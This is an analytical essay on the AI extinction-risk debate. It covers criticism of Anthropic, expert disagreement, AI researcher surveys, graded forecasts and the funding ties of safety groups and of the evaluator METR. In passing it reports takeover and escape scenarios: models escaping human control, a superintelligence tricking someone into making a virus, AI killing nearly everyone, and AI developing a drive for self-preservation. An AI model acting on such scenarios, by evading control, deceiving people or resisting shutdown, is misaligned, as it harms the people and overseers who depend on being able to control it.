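The signatories' best evidence was the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which anyone can check by comparing the two versions. They were also right that Anthropic was using its models to speed up its own research. According to Mint, Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Tegmark accused the company of warning in public while boasting to investors "in private", but the boast appears in a filing that Anthropic made public before the sale. This weakens the claim that Anthropic hid the boast,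 but it doesn't answer the charge that the company is racing towards something it calls dangerous.

The evidence on lobbying was mixed. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic had resisted California's SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and another bill, the AEGIS Act. But Anthropic eventually supported the RAISE Act and, cautiously, SB 1047. There was stronger evidence for the charge that Anthropic had privately argued for federal law to override state law, because Anthropic's own leaked draft would have overridden it.

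Nobody offered a technical test of Anthropic's models, so "not a safe AI company" is a judgement about the company's conduct and strategy. It does not establish that Claude is more dangerous than ChatGPT or Gemini. The National reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond. Amodei had already addressed most of the charges in his reply to Calvin the month before.

The dispute rests on a disagreement about strategy that better conduct by Anthropic would not resolve. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier raises standards for the others. *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, a column in Mint, asks why a sudden leap in AI abilities would be safer if it happened at Anthropic first. Soares thinks it would not be, and compares the race to a bus heading for a cliff, where the passengers should brake before they argue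 about the odds of going over. He thinks Anthropic would have to stop even if every sacrifice on Amodei's list were sincere.

### What the statement changed

The signatories made no specific request to investors, and the flotation went ahead the next day. Its going ahead does not show that investors rejected the criticism, because they could have believed all of it and still expected Anthropic to make money. A company that weakens its promise to pause may be a better investment.

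The statement did make it harder for opponents of regulation to treat Anthropic and the safety advocates as a single group. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile commentary, distinguishes people who want Anthropic to win the race from people who want to stop it. But it accuses both of wanting to take power from ordinary citizens, so recognising the split did not lead to trust in either side. A less hostile listener could give the advocates some credit for criticising a company that many of their opponents accuse them of serving.

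Amodei's second essay appeared twelve days after the statement and went further than the leaked draft bill. The timing alone does not show that the signatories influenced him, because he had been under pressure over the draft since October.

Opponents of regulation could also use the same facts. A week after the flotation, Wilcox (2026) argued in the conservative outlet The Blaze that Anthropic's revised commitments made its warnings hypocritical, and cited the communications firm's work for Coxon as a reason to examine the safety movement as a whole. He concluded that Congress should reject the rules Anthropic wants, whereas many of the statement's signatories want much stricter ones.

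## Expertise, disagreement among experts and the record of past predictions

A researcher who gives up money to issue a warning shows that he believes it, but not that it is right. Most people rely on experts to judge whether the warning is right. They can't check Hinton's reasoning about neural networks, so they judge him by his prizes, his career and what other scientists think of him.

Relying on experts works well while they agree. When they disagree in public, a listener has to decide which expert to believe, and prizes may not help. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio think AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun has called such fears preposterous.

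In *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014), Aklin and Urpelainen found that a modest amount of disagreement among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. In *Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement* (2017), Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues asked Americans about experts' conflicting forecasts. People with little education or knowledge of a topic tended to think some of the experts were incompetent, while those who said they knew more suspected financial or ideological bias. The most educated people were more likely to blame the complexity of the subject. If AI follows this pattern, the people who read most about Hinton and LeCun may be the most likely to suspect them of financial bias.

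### Hinton, Bengio and their critics

Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His main argument is that people have never made anything more intelligent than themselves and do not know whether they can live with it. Bengio worries most about AI systems that act in the world instead of only answering questions. He told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to escape human control were "on the horizon".

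The same article shows how loosely the press uses the word "expert". Its five "leading AI experts" include Coxon, who had trained models for three years, and Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades but has no university degree. Neither fact makes their arguments wrong, but Hinton's Nobel Prize is not evidence of the other four's expertise.

LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with aircraft. He also thinks that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world and will not reach human-level intelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus agrees with him about the limits of language models but not about regulation. Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter and testified alongside Altman that May in favour of a new regulator, because he thinks unreliable systems are dangerous in careless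 or malicious hands. His doubts about the technology are therefore not a reason for a senator to oppose regulating it.

All four men have had commercial interests in AI. Hinton worked for Google and invested early in Cohere, which develops language models. Bengio co-founded Element AI, later sold to ServiceNow, and now leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and depends on donors. LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta, which opposed California's SB 1047, and then founded a company to build an alternative to language models. He gains if investors believe language models are a dead end. Marcus has founded two AI companies, and his books and newsletter depend on his reputation as a critic. These interests favor different positions, so they do little to explain why the four disagree.

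Scientists' numerical estimates of the danger look more precise than they are. *p(doom)* is the field's slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% for LeCun, about 50% for Hinton and almost 100% for Yudkowsky, taken from a collection kept by the campaign group PauseAI. Hinton more recently gave a figure of 10%, but the BBC had asked him only about the next decade, so his two estimates may not be comparable.

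In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof and compares claims that can't be disproved to religious arguments. Nobody can test a prediction of extinction as a whole, but specialists can examine its individual steps. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, suggests that a superintelligent system could trick someone into making a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that the temperature, sequence and surroundings all have to be right, and one mistake ruins the result. They disagree about how far intelligence can replace trial and error in a laboratory, a question on which Xing's training in microbiology counts for more than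 Hinton's or LeCun's prize.

### What surveys of researchers find

Surveying many researchers avoids relying on a few famous ones. The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, the group that also tested written arguments on the public. It contacts researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. Among other things, it asks them by what year they think there is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

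| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey of AI researchers only in September 2026, although the researchers had answered it in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the fullest account of the results. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

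The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average rose much less, from the 16.2% that Kestin and Soares cite for 2023 to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median that far. It would therefore be misleading to say that researchers' fears doubled. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% also varied between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording.

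Wording has an even larger effect on the predicted dates. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a date of 2042 when asked when machines could take over every task, but 2098 when asked about every occupation. If machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job too, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. The answers are better evidence of how uncertain researchers are than of when machines will be able to do all this work.

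Worry about extinction did not lead the researchers to agree on policy. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. However, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Advocates can fairly cite the survey against the claim that only a few alarmists worry about extinction, but not as evidence that researchers as a group support a slowdown.

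All these answers predate the Hugging Face breach. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026, and almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be good. With so few respondents, the figure for a slowdown could easily be nine points too high or too low, so it does not show that opinion has changed since 2024.

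### Who was invited and who answered

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2024 did not respond. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the results exaggerate the field's concern. A reader raised this objection to the previous edition in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys.

Some researchers declined to take AI Impacts' survey because they disliked the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who refused because many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear doom. Some questions asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because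 the survey did not say how AI would cause extinction. Both men also doubted that researchers' guesses are worth much. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to existential risk.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or not at all about these effects gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. This match is the best evidence that committed safety advocates did not produce the result. Grace also says that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders.

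The importance of refusals like Dietterich's depends on how common they were. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which about a tenth of non-respondents had skipped the survey because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high. If a tenth of those who did not answer in 2024 thought the danger negligible, and the rest resembled those who did answer, the share of all invited researchers who put the risk at 10% or more would fall from 51% to 46%. If half of them thought the danger negligible, it would fall to 28%, which would still be a large minority for a risk of this size.

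The invitation list has gaps that a higher response rate would not fix. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The list probably also includes too few researchers at frontier companies, because their employers now publish less. Adding AI ethics researchers might lower the average estimate of extinction risk, while adding more researchers from frontier companies might raise it.

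The non-profit Palisade Research published videos of twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of those companies, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Their colleague Mary Phuong advises viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

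Researchers seem much less concerned about extinction when asked what worries them most. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, reports that only about 3% of some 3,700 researchers in a University College London survey named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, although Karanam presents it as a corrective to talk of extinction. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI-generated falsehoods, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, according to Grace.

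Readers of headlines about "catastrophe" also need to know how the term was defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, and they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The survey counted any loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Hurricane Katrina did that much damage, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

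Surveys of different groups of experts can give different results, even on a simple question about AI's long-term effects. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of practitioners took a favourable view, compared with 56% of the experts Pew surveyed.

### Why experts disagree

Severin Field ran a survey to look for the beliefs behind these disagreements, and also used it to test passages by Russell, Joy and Aschenbrenner. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

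Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to say that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to say that advanced systems would develop a drive for self-preservation and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters overlapped. In the whole sample, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks were overstated, so at least 20% said both.

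Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% had a fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence" (the idea that systems with different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on). People who knew such terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it.

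Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Being worried may also lead people to read more about safety. Much of the correlation could come from the few safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were worried. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Respondents also did not need to know the term to hold the idea, since 51% agreed that advanced systems would develop a drive for self-preservation.

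Safety advocates sometimes dismiss famous critics for not having read their work, and they could say this of LeCun. He could reply that they do not understand the systems they fear, citing Field's finding that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

Researchers may agree more about specific dangers than about extinction. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for themselves. That would make it harder for experts outside the companies to check what experts inside them say.

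### Safety advocates and ethics researchers

The 2023 pause letter began by citing research on AI's risks, including a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Mitchell and a fourth researcher. All four rejected the letter within days. They wrote that the harms came from companies that exploited workers, took people's data and concentrated power, and that talk of powerful "digital minds" hid who was responsible. Sasha Luccioni, then a researcher at Hugging Face, argued in Wired that the letter distracted from existing harms.

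They charged that warnings of extinction took attention away from present victims, and that such warnings served companies by making their products sound powerful and by steering legislators towards future systems instead of those already on sale. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against the first claim as far as ordinary readers are concerned. The second has some support, since in 2023 OpenAI tried to lighten European rules while calling for oversight of future systems.

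Hinton made the quarrel worse in May 2023, when CNN asked him about the concerns Gebru had raised at Google, which forced her out in 2020. He said they were less "existentially serious" than his own. Ethics researchers had risked their careers to criticise a technology company years before he did, and many of them resented the attention he received.

The two sides have since cooperated mostly when they shared an opponent. In 2025 both fought a plan in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, because it threatened rules on discrimination as well as catastrophic risk. After the Hugging Face breach, the public interest groups that wrote to Congress raised the kind of incident safety advocates had long warned about, but blamed it on OpenAI's decisions, much as Bender would. Bengio has also brought the two sides closer through the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs and which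 covers bias, privacy and fake images as well as loss of control.

Bender has stayed apart, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat people who promise an AI paradise and people who fear an AI apocalypse as believers in the same hype. Khlaaf's comments in September 2026 show that the scientific dispute also remains. The two sides can most easily ally on rules they want for different reasons, such as outside audits and liability. Allying on a ban on superintelligence is much harder, because supporting a ban means taking superintelligence seriously.

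### Warnings about GPT-2 and the pause letter

Opponents of regulation often say that AI alarms have been wrong before, and their favourite example is OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. Two computer science graduates built a similar model that August. When OpenAI later released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

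The alarm looks excessive in hindsight, but OpenAI had not predicted a disaster. It said it was unsure, and it released larger versions in stages while watching for harm. OpenAI was wrong about which model would be good enough to cause the dangers it listed, but those dangers were real for later models, and false information is now researchers' top worry.

The pause letter made no dated prediction either. Companies did not pause for six months. They have since released many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and none has caused a catastrophe. But the letter mainly asked for time to develop safety measures, and nobody can know what companies would have done with that time. It also claimed that developers could not reliably control their systems, and the events of July 2026 supported that claim.

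A forecast that something will happen by a certain date is wrong if it doesn't happen, but a warning about a risk can be right even if the harm never comes. If Hinton's 10% estimate is correct, there is still a 90% chance that humanity will survive the decade and people will say he was wrong.

By Bayes' rule, surviving the decade would be only weak evidence against a 10% risk. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the true risk over the decade is 10% or zero. After ten safe years, the listener's belief in the 10% risk should fall only from 50% to 47%. If the choice were between 95% and zero, belief in the 95% risk should fall to about 5%. The more certain the warning, the more a safe decade counts against it. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of disaster, but only if someone builds superhuman AI, so safe years before then are not evidence against their warning.

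This also makes such warnings frustrating to argue about, because the people who issue them lose little when nothing happens. Listeners can reasonably ask for intermediate predictions that could be proved wrong sooner, such as how AI agents will behave in a test.

Prevention can also make a justified warning look mistaken. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers before the year 2000, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the work had succeeded. Others thought the danger had been exaggerated, since countries that prepared much less also had few problems. Comparing countries provides the right kind of evidence, but a warning about human extinction can't be tested that way because it concerns every country at once.

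### Forecasts that people have graded

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Larsen and three co-authors, is easier to check because it makes specific predictions. It describes, almost month by month, how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. It has two endings, and in one of them AI kills nearly everyone.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most predictions that could not be measured were on course. The scenario had expected a score of 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best model reached about 75%. At 65% of the pace, a development the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three.

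The forecasters had reason to be lenient because they were grading their own work, but they still reported that their forecast had been too fast. Kokotajlo had also moved his own estimate later by several years during 2025, which critics treated as a retreat. The dates then moved earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November update, whose title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

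Someone who revises a forecast as evidence arrives is following Bayes' rule, but a listener who hears 2027, then 2030, then 2027 may reasonably treat the date as little better than a guess. The scenario's record on AI progress also provides little evidence about its worst ending, which depends on the goals superintelligent systems would have.

### Sceptics' forecasts

Some predictions about the limits of AI have failed more clearly. In January 2022, LeCun said on a podcast that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, not even "GPT-5000". Language models could answer such questions within about a year. LeCun can reply that a model can write a correct sentence without understanding physics, but this makes his claim harder to test.

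Marcus published an essay in March 2022 called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". OpenAI announced a greatly improved image generator a month later and ChatGPT in November. The title was wrong about the pace of progress, but his main complaint, that such systems confidently state falsehoods, remained right for years. In late 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage gave Marcus odds of ten to one. Public bets like this make experts easier to judge because both sides agree in advance on what would count as being wrong.

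In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. But demand for radiologists kept growing. He later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He had overestimated how fast a technical ability would change a profession, which is a reason for caution about his predictions of how fast AI will change the world.

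In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) made forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the early results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Experts had given AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, and the superforecasters, who were much less worried about extinction, were further off.

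The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk, so the worried participants' success on short-term questions does not show that they are right about extinction. Predicting what AI can do is a different skill from predicting whether it will turn against people, and only the first has a record to judge.

### Do false alarms destroy trust?

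Most research on false alarms concerns weather forecasting, where warnings are common and people soon learn whether they came true. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the previous warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. People in areas with more false alarms had probably become slower to take shelter.

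A single false alarm may do little harm. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) studied coastal residents of the Carolinas who had been told to evacuate for a hurricane that largely missed them. When a second hurricane approached that summer, the earlier false alarm had little influence on their decisions. But *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people trusted the National Weather Service less if they thought it often issued false tornado warnings, and also if they thought it often failed to warn of tornadoes.

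Experts who dismiss a danger therefore risk their credibility too. According to a *Bloomberg* article carried by Insider.gr (2026), the "doomers" seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, until the incidents of summer 2026 strengthened their case. People who had said that AI systems would do nothing their developers did not intend then had to explain why they had not foreseen those incidents.

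The way a forecaster expresses a warning also affects whether people follow it. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. They followed the advice less often when it produced more false alarms, and slightly reducing false alarms did not help much. Telling participants the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice.

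Meteorologists can calculate probabilities from thousands of earlier nights, but Hinton has no comparable record from which to calculate the probability of extinction. He can still say "10%, and nobody knows how to estimate it", which allows for the possibility that the disaster won't happen. A campaigner who tells a senator that everyone will die by 2030 may get more attention this year, but will be much easier to dismiss in 2031 if the prediction has failed.

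## Who funds the advocates, and how the funding is used against them

People who cannot judge a forecast of disaster can still check who funds the forecaster. Most groups that warn about AI depend on donations, and much of the money comes from a few technology fortunes, some of which include shares in Anthropic. Opponents of regulation conclude that the campaigners, the journalists who report their warnings and the evaluators who would test AI models all serve one company.

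### How a tie becomes an accusation

The argument against these groups is guilt by association. A critic shows that a group took money from a certain donor, or that one of its employees is married to someone at an AI company. The audience infers that the donor or the company controls what the group says, and discounts the group's claims. Critics can usually document the tie, but they rarely offer evidence of control.

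A group may agree with its donor because the donor pressured it or because he chose a group that already shared his views. A grant does not make a campaigner who already feared AI less sincere. But a donor who funds ten like-minded groups can make their view seem to have more independent support than it does.

Accusations with many steps are also less likely to be true than they sound. Suppose an accusation is true only if a donor owns shares in a company, cares about their value, puts pressure on an evaluator and gets his way. If each step has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the accusation has a 24% chance. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, so extra steps can make a weak accusation more convincing.

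### Where the money comes from

The largest funder of AI safety work is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Wilcox points out that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

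Open Philanthropy and Anthropic also have close personal ties. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, in 2017 and joined Anthropic in 2025. Her brother Dario had earlier advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky disclosed the marriage while he was still at Open Philanthropy. He said his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding.

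The table shows how four organisations connect to these people. It draws on their published accounts, grant records and press reports.

| Organisation | Important sources of money | Ties to Anthropic's founders or investors |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015; cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin in 2021 | Tallinn co-founded it |
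| Center for AI Safety | More than $9 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023 | Moskovitz's money, through Open Philanthropy |
| METR, which evaluates AI models | Foundations, pooled funds and individuals | The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly finances, has recommended grants to it |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Coefficient Giving, which supplied most of its funding as of 2025 | Moskovitz's money, through Coefficient Giving |

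ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has a looser connection to Anthropic. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, previously worked at Conjecture, an AI start-up whose early investors included Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried also invested in Anthropic, but that does not give Anthropic any say over ControlAI.

People at these groups have criticized Anthropic, which is strong evidence that these ties don't give the company control over them. Dossier lists the leaders of ControlAI, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute among those who signed the MisAnthropic Statement against Anthropic. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the Tarbell Center's publication Transformer, wrote that the company's draft bill put business before safety. This criticism is not evidence against selection by the donors, because they chose people who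 already took existential risk seriously, and such people can still despise Anthropic.

Tarbell gives grants to news organisations and pays for fellows to work in newsrooms. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Coefficient Giving's records show $3.7 million in grants to Tarbell, which says it does not let donors control its reporting. Donors can still influence how much coverage a subject gets. A newspaper that gets a free reporter to cover AI will probably publish more about AI than it would have paid for itself, even if every article is accurate.

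### Effective altruism after FTX

Many of these donors and researchers come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It focused mainly on global poverty at first and later turned to existential risk. Until late 2022, Bankman-Fried was its most famous donor. He financed the FTX Future Fund, which committed about $160 million in its first months, some of it to AI safety.

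FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Groups that had taken his money had to explain what they would do with it. The Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of, said it would return $1.25 million. FTX's new managers asked the Center for AI Safety for records of $6.5 million in payments.

FTX had also put $500 million into Anthropic. Its bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers, so the investment no longer gives anyone connected with Bankman-Fried a stake in the company. Protos still compares Amodei with Bankman-Fried, calling him another "curly-haired billionaire and Effective Altruist", but concedes that nobody accuses Amodei of stealing customers' deposits.

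In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December it reported that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, whose researchers had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics saw the funding as a way for the foundation's billionaire donor to place his own people where laws are written. Horizon and RAND denied that the donor decided what advice their staff gave.

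Congressional offices have few technical experts, so a fellow who costs them nothing is hard to refuse. But the arrangement gives a donor influence over which kind of expert they get, even if nobody tells the fellow what to say. The same was true of a programme that attracted much less anger. Politico also reported in December 2023 that Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, which all had a direct commercial interest in AI legislation, had helped to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

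Some people in the field reacted to the scandal by playing down their connection with effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, although her husband had co-founded one of the movement's main institutions. She may well have meant it, since people can share donors and friends with a movement without identifying with it. But anyone can look up the connection, so such denials let critics question advocates' honesty as well as their funding.

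### The charge against METR

In his September essay, Amodei named METR as a suitable outside evaluator. Two days later the Substack writer Bass (2026) posted on X that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. The post soon had nearly five million views. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators' ties to effective altruism had become a problem for officials and companies looking for someone everyone could trust.

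The payroll claim is false if taken literally. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it says in its conflict policy that it has never been paid for assessments that identify a company. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The rule used to be looser. METR's founder once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers.

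METR accepts free access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge customers for. It uses them for general research as well as evaluations. These gifts are worth money, and a company could withdraw them.

Bass's more serious claim is that METR depends on Anthropic's share price through Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. He puts the foundation's stake at more than $7.7 billion, which is roughly 0.8% of Anthropic at its May valuation of $965 billion. But Forbes had estimated that the foundation held up to 0.8%, so Bass presented a maximum as a minimum. He also says that these shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Its latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic. Forbes said the shares had gone to an unnamed non-profit vehicle.

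The available records do not establish that Moskovitz's money is important to METR. The donors METR names include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and employees of the trading firm Jane Street, but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* nevertheless states that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. Open Philanthropy did support the Alignment Research Center before METR split from it in 2023. METR's list also ends with "many others", and some of the pooled funds on it may have passed on Moskovitz's money. The claim is therefore unproven. METR announced $71 million in new funding over six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), and it would be worthwhile for an organisation with that much funding to settle the claim by publishing every large donor and the amount given.

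Even if Moskovitz were a major donor to METR, Anthropic's share price would give METR little reason to flatter the company. If a damning report cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, and its shares made up three-quarters of his wealth, he would be 7.5% poorer. If he then cut all his grants in proportion, METR would lose 7.5% of what he gave it. METR could lose far more if other donors discovered that it had hidden a danger. Moskovitz could also punish METR by giving it nothing, but Bass offers no evidence that he has ever threatened to, and Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares.

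Part of Bass's argument still holds. As Anthropic becomes more valuable, its early investors have more to give to groups that warn about AI, so the warnings can become louder without new evidence of danger. Legislators should therefore not treat the number of organisations, reports and fellowships as a measure of how dangerous AI is.

HotAir goes further and says that outside auditors are legally separate from Anthropic, "but not functionally so", partly because their staff have lived and slept together. Gossip about who shares a house is poor evidence of whether a test result is sound. A more relevant connection is that Ajeya Cotra, who is listed on METR's staff page, previously helped direct AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. Friends and former colleagues may give each other the benefit of the doubt without being paid to, and readers of METR's reports are entitled to know about such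 connections.

### What the evaluators' contracts allow

The terms of an evaluator's work matter more than its donors' investments. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems in October. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted much more control over publication, and a source said Anthropic had since become more open.

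These terms are a clear improvement on those of METR's early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said that nobody should consider METR to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because those projects were informal and took place under non-disclosure agreements. METR has since also criticised Anthropic's work, recommending larger and more detailed surveys of how the company's staff use its models in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), though it did not object to how Anthropic presented its evidence.

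Anthropic chose METR and can decline to invite it back. METR depends on such invitations to evaluate closed models. METR's *Featured Research* labels its evaluations of Claude and GPT models as partnerships, and only those of the open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. SecureBio, another non-profit working with Anthropic, has less freedom than METR because it needs the company's approval to publish.

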